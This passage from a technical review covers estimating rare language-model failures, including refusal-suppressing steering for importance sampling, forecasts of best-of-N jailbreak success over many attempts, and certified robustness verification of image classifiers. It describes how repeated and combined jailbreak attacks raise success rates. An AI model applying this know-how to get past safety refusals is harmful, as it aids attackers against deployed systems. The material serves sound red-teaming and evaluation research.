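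In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five language models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, so some of the increase may come from false alarms among the 10,000 answers per request.

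To avoid drawing 10,000 answers each time, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made the model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations, then sampled answers from this steered model. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model. Strong steering makes harmful answers common but also makes the weights vary widely, so they also blended the steered model with the original, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens, and searched for the best combination of settings.

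The method matched plain sampling's estimates using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 of a harmful answer, whereas 500 answers from the original model would include one only about 5% of the time. The method needs access to the model's weights, and its estimates include the judge's errors.

Small changes in wording had a large effect on the estimated failure probability. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more persuasive. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. Nobody verified the first figure, since plain sampling with 10,000 answers can't measure a probability that small. Plain sampling did confirm that the rewrites with the highest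 estimates produced harmful answers quickly. A low failure probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings, which is why Angell and colleagues also made extreme-value forecasts for requests they hadn't tested.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that draws every token from the original model. The method pauses at intervals, groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Suppose 95 of 100 unfinished answers look harmless and 5 look risky, each with a weight of 0.01. The method copies the risky answers and thins out the harmless ones until each group has 50. The harmless answers now weigh 0.019 each and the risky ones 0.001. If 10 of the risky answers end in failure and none of the harmless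 ones do, the estimated failure rate is 1%. The method's estimate is correct on average even if the grouping is poor.

Bad grouping still makes the estimate noisier. On a prompt for a children's story, where the failure was a toxic continuation, the best grouping was as precise as plain sampling with 2.2 times as many samples. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was only as precise as plain sampling with 0.38 times as many samples, and random grouping with 0.18 times as many. Even with the best grouping, the estimates averaged $1.29 \times 10^{-5}$ with a standard deviation of $2.00 \times 10^{-5}$ across 40 runs, so a single run is unreliable.

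Liu and colleagues report that their best versions came within 1% to 4% of the reference value, which is too uncertain to show which method is most accurate. It comes from about 13 failures in a million samples, so its 95% interval runs from about $0.7 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$. The spread between runs is a better guide. The steered proposal method had a standard deviation of $3.72 \times 10^{-5}$ here, worse than plain sampling with the same number of answers, so its 10- to 20-fold saving evidently doesn't apply to every task.

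Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability of failure about sevenfold, and re-estimated it from the same answers. The ensembles' estimates mostly stayed within a few percent of the new reference value, while the steered proposal's estimate was 58% too low because that model had concentrated on the original kind of failure.

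### Training a model to fail

Iterative unalignment, the method of Yang and colleagues, goes further than steering by training a copy of the model to produce the failure more often, with a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. The program adjusts the penalty's strength during training based on how evenly the importance weights are spread. The trained copy then supplies the samples.

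They tested it on 319 rare events with two language models. Most of the events were appearances of a particular token in a short output, because they could calculate accurate reference values for these down to $10^{-9}$. For events rarer than one in 10 million on the smaller model, 95% of estimates from 128 samples of the trained copy were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true value. Estimates this imprecise can still distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk. Including training, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling for events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million.

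For more common events, training uses more resources than it saves. The table shows results for events in which three given words appear in order. Sample counts are the number of samples needed for an estimate to fall within a factor of ten of the true value 95% of the time.

| Probability of the event | Samples needed, original model | Samples needed, trained copy | Efficiency gain, including training |
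|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 times |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 times |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| 1 in 170,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

The most serious error is the one shown in the earlier example with scattered failures. If training amplifies some ways of failing and neglects others, the samples will contain only the first kind, their weights will look normal, and the estimate will be too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their check on the weights can't detect failures that never appear in a batch. The method also needs a smooth training signal that rises as the failure becomes more likely. When the failure is the appearance of a token, the token's probability at each step works well. A judgement such as "this answer is harmful" has no equally obvious signal, so the method could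 be much less efficient on realistic failures.

### Low failure probability, high worst-case failure rate

Even a perfect estimate of the failure probability barely constrains the worst-case failure rate, because an input counts as a worst-case failure if any of its variants fails, however unlikely that variant is.

Logistic regression shows how much more an attacker can change a score than random noise can. If all $n$ pixel weights have size $m$, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$ can lower the score by $\epsilon m n$. Uniform random noise with the same limit changes the score with a standard deviation of only $\epsilon m\sqrt{n/3}$. The attacker's change is $\sqrt{3n}$ times as large, which is 96 times for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. If such an image's score is ten of these standard deviations above zero, random noise will cause a mistake less than once in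 $10^{23}$ tries, but an attacker can cause one with about a tenth of the permitted change.

Neural networks show the same pattern. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues trained networks of one design on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack and with uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, close to the usual limit of 8/255. They measured failures under noise only on images that the network labelled correctly without it, but measured failures under AutoAttack on all images. To make the columns comparable, the failure probabilities below also count the images that each network mislabelled without noise, assuming that noise doesn't correct them.

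| Training | Correct labels that survive noise | Failure probability, all images | Worst-case failure rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.64% | 7.4% | 100% |
| On images with random noise | 99.12% | 6.7% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 99.63% | 16.5% | 53.7% |

The network trained on noisy images has the lowest failure probability, yet AutoAttack found a misclassified variant of every image. The adversarially trained network has by far the lowest worst-case failure rate but the highest failure probability, because it makes more mistakes on clean images. For the standard network, noise changed the predicted label at most 1% of the time on 90% of the images it had classified correctly, but AutoAttack found a misclassified variant of all of them.

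Wu and Hilton suggest a way to bring the two quantities closer. A tester could define a distribution that gives every input that might occur in deployment some probability, however small, and then estimate the failure probability under it. If that probability were exactly zero, none of those inputs could cause the failure. But a particular attack might have a probability of $10^{-100}$ or less under such a broad distribution. Splitting with a cut-off would return zero for that attack, and so would importance sampling unless its search found the attack.

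## Predicting success over many attempts from a few

The failure probability describes an attacker who makes one random attempt, and the worst-case failure rate describes an attacker who finds every failure that exists. Many real attackers are between the two, because they can keep trying and might make thousands of attempts on each target (an input or harmful request they want to get through). Testers can often make only a hundred or so attempts per target, so they have to forecast how often attackers would succeed with more.

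If each attempt on a target succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The attack success rate within $k$ attempts is the average of this quantity over all targets. It depends on how $p$ varies between targets as well as on the average $p$, which is 1% in every row below.

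| Single-attempt rates | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every target has a rate of 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Half have 0.1% and half have 1.9% | 1% | 9.2% | 47% | 82% |
| One target in 100 always breaks, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The first and last rows are the extremes. An extra percentage point of $p$ raises the formula's value less when $p$ is already high, so for a given average, equal rates produce the most successes. An average single-attempt rate of 1% can therefore lead to a success rate anywhere from 1% to 63% after 100 attempts.

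Variation between targets has a large effect in practice. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The single-attempt success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but success within 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave others that had almost no chance a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts.

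### Fitting a power law

Most of the evidence on repeated attempts comes from language models that refuse harmful requests, but the arithmetic is the same for a filter in front of the model. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, introduced the attack that retries each request with random variations. They tested it on 159 harmful requests and found that the success rate after $N$ attempts roughly follows

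$$-\log \mathrm{ASR}(N) = a N^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each model and type of input. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. A curve of this form through those two points has $b \approx 0.28$. It gives 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000.

To test how well the formula forecasts, Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio, or 4.6 overall. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

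People checked every answer that the automatic grader had flagged, which removed false positives but made some curves seem to level off when they might have kept rising. The program had already stopped attacking each request at its first flagged answer, so if a person overruled the grader, the request counted as unbroken even though the attack had attempts left.

### Where the power law comes from

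A power law is surprising because the chance that a single target survives falls exponentially with the number of attempts. A target that each attempt has a 1% chance of breaking has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the slower decline in the average survival rate to the hardest targets.

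After $k$ attempts, most of the unbroken targets are those with rates below roughly $1/k$. If the share of targets with rates below $x$ is proportional to $x^b$, the unbroken share is therefore proportional to $k^{-b}$. With $b = 0.28$, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share only about in half. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law if and only if the single-attempt rates have this kind of distribution near zero. (When success is close to 100%, $-\log \mathrm{ASR}$ is almost equal to the unbroken share, so this matches the formula of Hughes and colleagues.)

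This explains an exception in the original data, where success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within its allowed attempts, so no group of extremely hard requests slowed the rise in the average success rate.

Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest estimating the distribution of single-attempt rates instead of fitting a line to the success curve. On synthetic data with a known exponent $b$, this reduced the relative error in $b$ about tenfold. They did not test how well the method predicts success rates for more attempts than they had data for.

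*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives statistical reasons why fitting a line works poorly. All the points on the curve come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much more certain than others. The early part of a curve can also follow a different power from the later part. In the paper's tests, line fitting sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. This is possible when the fitted formula makes the success rate itself a power of $k$, but not with the formula of Hughes and colleagues.

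### Forecasts from a beta distribution

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that single-attempt rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$, the unbroken share is then approximately

$$1-\mathrm{ASR}(N) \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

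where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The tester makes $n$ attempts on each target and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best explain the numbers of successes. The most accurate version of the forecast starts from the success rate already measured at $n$ attempts:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) \approx 1-\big(1-\mathrm{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

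If 60% of targets break within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is $1 - 0.4 \times 10^{-0.3}$, or 80%.

A small $\alpha$ means that many targets have rates near zero, so success grows slowly. With an average rate of 1% and $\alpha = 1$, the attack breaks 50% of targets in 100 attempts and 91% in 1,000. With the same average and $\alpha = 0.1$, it breaks 22% and 37%. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small $\alpha$ means rapid growth, but their formula implies the opposite.)

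They used 100 attempts per request to predict success within 1,000 attempts, for three attacks, two language models and two automatic graders. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini with one of the graders. The simple forecast substitutes each request's observed success rate directly for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$.

| Attack | Actual success within 1,000 | Simple forecast | Beta forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
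| Random variations | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attack text | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to reword requests | nearly 100% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

The simple forecast is too low because it treats any request that survived 100 attempts as unbreakable. Over all 12 combinations, its average error was 12.0 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the beta forecast, whose largest error was 6 points. With 200 attempts per request, the beta method also predicted how many attempts an attack would need to reach 95% success. In three cases it predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

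The better attack can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variations did worse than ADV-LLM on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

Kazdan and colleagues use the same distribution but spend more of their attempts on hard targets. Each new attempt goes to the target with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the one with the fewest attempts. This makes sense because targets that break 25% and 75% of the time will both break early, so the difference between them hardly affects the forecast. From an average of 1 to 100 attempts per target, they predicted success within 10 to 1,000 attempts. Their forecasts were generally closer than those of older methods to reference data with 10,000 attempts per target. They warn that AI companies need forecasts several orders of magnitude further out, which the study could not test.

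### Targets that may never break

A single beta distribution doesn't always fit the success rates across requests. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, others rarely, and a large share never succeeded in 100 attempts. Fitting these results required an extra group of requests with a success rate of exactly zero.

Testing a request 100 times can't distinguish a failure rate of zero from a rate of one in 10,000, since a request with the second rate will survive 100 attempts 99% of the time. Over 10,000 attempts, however, that request has a 63% chance of breaking. If 30% of requests could have either rate, the forecast for 10,000 attempts differs by 19 percentage points depending on which rate we assume for them. Under a single beta distribution, every request eventually breaks, so the forecast always approaches 100%. Because the forecast depends so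 much on the assumption, only failures that testers have actually found should count towards the lower bound on the worst-case failure rate.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the power law has a fixed exponent. In attacks on a small open model, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Biroli's model assumes that the logarithms of the single-attempt rates roughly follow a bell curve. This implies fewer extremely hard targets than a beta distribution does, so the share of targets still unbroken falls faster and faster as attempts accumulate. This would fit Hughes and colleagues' finding that power-law forecasts were too low where final success was high.

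Biroli fitted the competing formulas to data from 100 random variations of each request and tested them on 10,000. On two models, Biroli's formula typically misestimated the unbroken share by a factor of 1.2, and the beta distribution by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. Biroli's fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 answers per request, more than the 10,000 attempts it predicted. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the shape of the curve but doesn't show that the method saves work.

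The curve's shape also depends on the size of the test set. When only the hardest target is left, the unbroken share falls exponentially because that target's chance of survival does. A tester could mistake this faster fall for a change in how the attack works, but a larger test set would have delayed it.

An automatic grader's false positives add up over many attempts, so they can inflate these forecasts too. When Biroli's main grader flagged one model's answers as harmful, people agreed only 14% of the time. But the formula also fitted the labels of a stricter grader, and people confirmed 79% of that grader's flags.

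### Forecasting the most dangerous query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address a slightly different problem. Instead of many attempts on each target, they consider many different queries and forecast how dangerous the worst one will be. Each query has its own probability of producing a particular harmful output. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the largest such probability among $n$ queries often follows

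$$-\log p_{\max}(n) \approx A\,n^{-d}.$$

This has the same form as the power law of Hughes and colleagues, but it predicts the worst query's probability instead of the share of targets broken. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies $-\log p_{\max}$ by two-thirds, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

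Jones and colleagues fitted the constants to the ten highest probabilities among 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the maximum among 10,000 to 90,000. The queries to Claude models were about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

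Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Better estimates of the individual probabilities could help, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining rare-event sampling with this kind of forecast.

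### Comparing rates from different studies

Two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same quantity and measure it accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published comparisons often fail to meet one or both conditions. One paper reported 89% success for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older attack. The new attack was scored on the best of 392 answers to each request, while the older one was scored on a single answer. An attack that succeeds in only 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

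Repeating the same request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 7B, at a high temperature, to each of 160 unmodified requests from another study. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In the original study, which allowed about 50 attempts, the best specialised attack scored 88% against Llama 2 and most scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different graders, but a new attack should at least outperform repetition with the same number of attempts.

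The meaning of a success rate also depends on the requests. The same set included ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break the rules for one request, be borderline for seven and be permissible for two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

Using the same grader for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Suppose the true attack success rate is 50% on each of two models, and the grader correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. If it flags 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones from the first model, the measured success rate is 60%. If it flags 76% and 16% from the second, the measured rate is 46%, and the 14-point difference comes entirely from the grader.

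### When the forecast fails

All the forecasts over repeated attempts assume that attempts are independent and that each target's success rate stays fixed. Attempts are not independent when they are almost identical. When Hughes and colleagues sent the same request repeatedly at a temperature of zero, which makes a model's answers nearly deterministic, 500 attempts were hardly better than one. If 100 attempts on a target with a 1% success rate consist of ten independent groups of ten, and every attempt in a group has the same outcome, the chance of at least one success is 9.6%, compared with 63% if all 100 attempts were independent.

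Attackers who learn from their failures can succeed much more often than forecast. If the success rate starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 46%, but a forecast based on the initial rate would be about 10%. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that use earlier results, and Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt. The reinforcement learning attack on Data Sentinel scored poorly until about midway through training, so an early forecast could have been badly wrong.

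A defender can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets to make. If each failed attempt carries a 5% risk of a permanent ban, an attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt will succeed at most 17% of the time, however many attempts they planned. Attackers with many accounts can get around this, so the forecast should use the number of attempts they could make across all accounts. A patch changes the success rates, so testers then need new measurements.

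A new attack can make the old curve irrelevant. Hughes and colleagues reduced the attempts needed for 74% success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274 by combining random variations with another known attack. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* reports that, across more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, more capable models were better attackers. A curve measured with one attacking model therefore doesn't apply to its successor.

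Even the type of curve may change. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that injecting attack text can turn slow, power-law growth into exponential growth, although Biroli suspects that such reported shifts come from small test sets. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* instead fits success against the attacker's computation with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Several of these curves may fit the first hundred attempts about equally well but give very different predictions for 10,000, so testers should compare forecasts from more than one formula and run the full number of attempts on at least a sample of targets.

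## Proving an upper bound on the failure rate

Forecasts of an attacker's success depend on the curve the tester assumes, and even a long search can miss failures. A proof avoids both problems because it covers every allowed variant of an input, including variants that no attack has tried. Each test input with a correct proof lowers the upper bound on the worst-case failure rate, and no later attack can raise the bound.

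The margin against a wrong label is the correct label's logit minus the wrong label's logit, and the classifier labels a variant correctly if every margin is positive. A verifier is a program that tries to prove this for all allowed variants, which requires showing that the smallest margin any of them can produce is positive. Computing that margin exactly is NP-hard (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*), so no known method is fast on every network.

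Verifiers usually compute a lower bound on the smallest margin rather than its exact value. To find it, they replace the set of outputs that the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to describe. If every margin is positive throughout the larger set, every margin is also positive throughout the real set inside it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* explains.

### Bounding a two-neuron network by hand

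Suppose an attacker can change one pixel, and let $x$ be the change as a fraction of the perturbation limit, so that $x$ can be anything from $-1$ to 1. The network has two neurons, and each outputs zero if its input is negative:

$$a = \max(0,\,x), \qquad b = \max(0,\,x-0.5), \qquad \text{margin} = 0.25 + a - 2b.$$

If the attacker leaves the pixel alone, $a$ and $b$ are both zero, the margin is 0.25 and the label is correct.

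Interval bounds track the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity, one layer at a time. Here $a$ must be between 0 and 1. The input to the second neuron is between $-1.5$ and 0.5, so $b$ must be between 0 and 0.5. The margin is smallest when $a$ is low and $b$ is high, so it is at least $0.25 + 0 - 2 \times 0.5 = -0.75$. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't rule out failures. The bound is too low because no single variant can have both $a = 0$, which requires $x$ to be zero or less, and $b = 0.5$, which requires $x = 1$.

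Linear relaxation gives a tighter bound by keeping track of how each neuron depends on $x$. It encloses each neuron's output between straight lines. Over the allowed range, $b$ is never above the line $0.25(x+1)$, which joins its values at the two ends, and $a$ is never below the line $\alpha x$ for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Substituting these lines gives

$$\text{margin} \ge 0.25 + \alpha x - 0.5(x+1) = -0.25 + (\alpha - 0.5)\,x.$$

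With a slope of 0 or 1, the bound is still $-0.75$. With a slope of 0.5, $x$ cancels out and the bound rises to $-0.25$, which is not enough to prove the label safe. If the constant in the margin were 0.6 instead of 0.25, linear relaxation would give 0.1 and prove the label safe, while interval bounds would give $-0.4$ and fail. In larger networks, verifiers search for good slopes by following a gradient.

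Splitting into cases gives the exact answer. If $x$ is at most 0.5, then $b$ is zero and the margin is $0.25 + a$, which is at least 0.25. If $x$ is above 0.5, both neurons are active, so $a = x$ and $b = x - 0.5$. The margin is then $1.25 - x$, which is also at least 0.25. The smallest margin is therefore 0.25, so no allowed change can alter the label.

### The cost of exact answers

One split was enough here, but a network with 50 neurons that could each be active or inactive has up to $2^{50}$ cases, about a quadrillion. Branch and bound avoids checking most of them. After each split, the verifier computes linear bounds for both cases, discards any case where these bounds prove the margin is positive, and splits the rest. The search ends with a proof, a failing variant or a timeout.

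An annual competition tests how well this works. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It used linear relaxation with branch and bound to find 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won every year from 2021 to 2025 (Zhou, Chavez et al., *Clip-and-Verify*). The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent.

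SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs PGD and then tries linear relaxation without any splitting, so its results show how much splitting contributes. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Part of the difference arose because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. The designers of some benchmarks had also removed problems that basic linear relaxation could solve, so that method would do better on a random set of images. Even so, loose bounds seem to have been a much bigger obstacle than weak attacks.

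Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Some errors are ordinary bugs. Others can arise because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on rounded numbers, which matters when a margin is close to zero. One benchmark tests for false proofs with planted counterexamples that attacks such as PGD rarely find. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

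### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify much larger networks because it needs only the classifier's output labels. The tester makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every pixel in each copy, and runs the classifier on all of them. A new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, outputs the label that the original classifier would give most often over all possible noise.

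Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let $p$ be a lower bound on the probability of the most common label. If $p$ is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. With noise of 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, so the certified radius is $0.5 \times 2.33$, or about 1.16.

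The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of labels. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The top label loses votes fastest when the region where the classifier assigns that label ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. If the top label has 99% of the votes, this boundary is 2.33 standard deviations of the noise away from the image. The attacker must move the image that far to reduce the label's share to one half, and any other arrangement with the same 99% requires at least as large a change.

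The tester has to estimate $p$ from a finite number of copies. A first batch identifies the likely top label, and a separate batch gives the lower bound on $p$, because using the same copies for both could bias the result. If every copy in the second batch gets that label, 688 copies are enough for a lower bound of 0.99 at 99.9% confidence. The radius grows slowly with more copies. With noise of 0.5, it is 1.60 if 10,000 copies all get that label and 1.91 if 100,000 do.

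The 99.9% confidence level covers only the randomness in the noise samples. For any one image, there is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the lower bound is higher than the true probability, which could make the radius too large. Across 1,000 images, that means at most one such error on average. If the lower bound is correct, the guarantee holds with certainty for every variant within the radius. The confidence level doesn't cover the choice of test images, so certified accuracy needs its own margin of error.

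The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original classifier, run once without noise, may still fail on a variant well inside the radius, so a developer who deploys it can't use the certificate. The deployed system has to take a vote over noisy copies of each input, and it can only use a limited number of them. Near the edge of the radius, the top label may have barely more than half of the probability, so the vote can still pick the wrong label. The system can abstain when the vote is close, but the tester must then decide whether an abstention counts as a failure.

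A certificate in one norm gives a weaker one in another. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 1.16 covers every change of up to about 5/255 per value. Covering the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, and reaching that radius with the same noise requires a lower bound of about 0.9998. More noise increases the radius for a given $p$, but it also hides more of the image, which tends to lower both $p$ and the accuracy of the smoothed classifier.

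### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The report on the 2026 competition includes results for six image classifiers that Kaulen trained to be easy to verify. For each classifier, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy. On every other image, either the classifier misclassified the original or the verifier found an allowed change that made it fail. The true share of images classified correctly under every allowed change therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the value in the last column.

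| Dataset and L-infinity limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
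| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The best classifier from Bartoldson and colleagues was 73.71% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best certified accuracy in the table at that limit is 35.49%, about 38 points lower. Even on clean images, the certified network is less accurate than the other network is under attack.

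The 38-point difference is mostly between the networks themselves, and loose proofs and weak attacks can explain little of it. The certified network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%, so a perfect verifier could add no more than 1.34 points to its certified accuracy. The networks differ in size and training data as well as training method, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from training for provability. But *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also reports that the best certifiable models still have a worse trade-off between robustness and accuracy than adversarially trained ones.

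Training for provability usually replaces the attack in adversarial training with interval bounds. At each step, the program computes an upper limit on the loss over all allowed variants and adjusts the weights to lower it. This limit includes impossible combinations, like $a = 0$ with $b = 0.5$ in the two-neuron example, so training penalises the network for failures that no variant can cause. A network can avoid the penalty by becoming simpler and less sensitive to its input, which probably lowers its clean accuracy. Even so, training with interval bounds currently gives better results than training with tighter bounds.

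Recent methods lose less accuracy by mixing the two approaches. MTL-IBP, the method behind the six networks, minimises a weighted average of the interval limit and the loss under an ordinary attack. Putting more weight on the attack loss generally gives higher clean accuracy but fewer proofs of robustness. Kaulen and colleagues tuned several such methods across this trade-off, whereas earlier papers had mostly compared one setting per method. They found much less recent progress than those papers suggested, especially at larger limits.

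Adversarially trained networks are hard to verify formally, so the 73.71% comes without a useful lower limit on robust accuracy. A failed proof doesn't show that an image has a variant that the network misclassifies, because the verifier's relaxation may be too loose. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports that networks trained with PGD often do well under verifiers that split cases until they reach an exact answer, while common verifiers that don't split fail to certify some of the same images. Exact verification is impractical for the largest networks. On typical adversarially trained classifiers, adding more attacks has usually lowered accuracy only slightly, so the uncertainty probably comes mostly from the difficulty of proving robustness rather than from weak attacks, though nobody has proved this.

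Slow proofs do matter at the smaller limit of 2/255. There, the wide CIFAR-10 network has 5.76 points less certified accuracy than the standard one, but more than twice as many timeouts. Its true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%, compared with 66.04% to 72.62% for the standard network. The wide network may therefore be the more robust of the two, with lower certified accuracy only because it is harder to verify.

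A certificate also doesn't indicate a low failure rate. At a limit of 8/255, the standard certified network has a worst-case failure rate of at least 63%, compared with at least 26% for the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. New attacks would have to more than double the 26% figure before the certified network became the safer choice. The certified network is preferable only for someone who needs a guarantee for particular images and can reject the rest.

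### CLEVER, an estimate mistaken for a bound

Another way to prove robustness is to limit how fast the margin can change. If the margin is 3 and no allowed change can lower it by more than 6 per unit of distance, then no failing variant lies within a distance of 0.5. The steepest rate of change is the Lipschitz constant. If $L_j$ is the constant for the margin against wrong label $j$, the guaranteed distance is

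$$\min_{j \ne y}\; \frac{z_y - z_j}{L_j}.$$

This is a valid lower bound on the size of the smallest failing change if $L_j$ is at least as large as the true constant over the region. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, and upper bounds that are easy to compute are often so high that the guaranteed distance is nearly zero.

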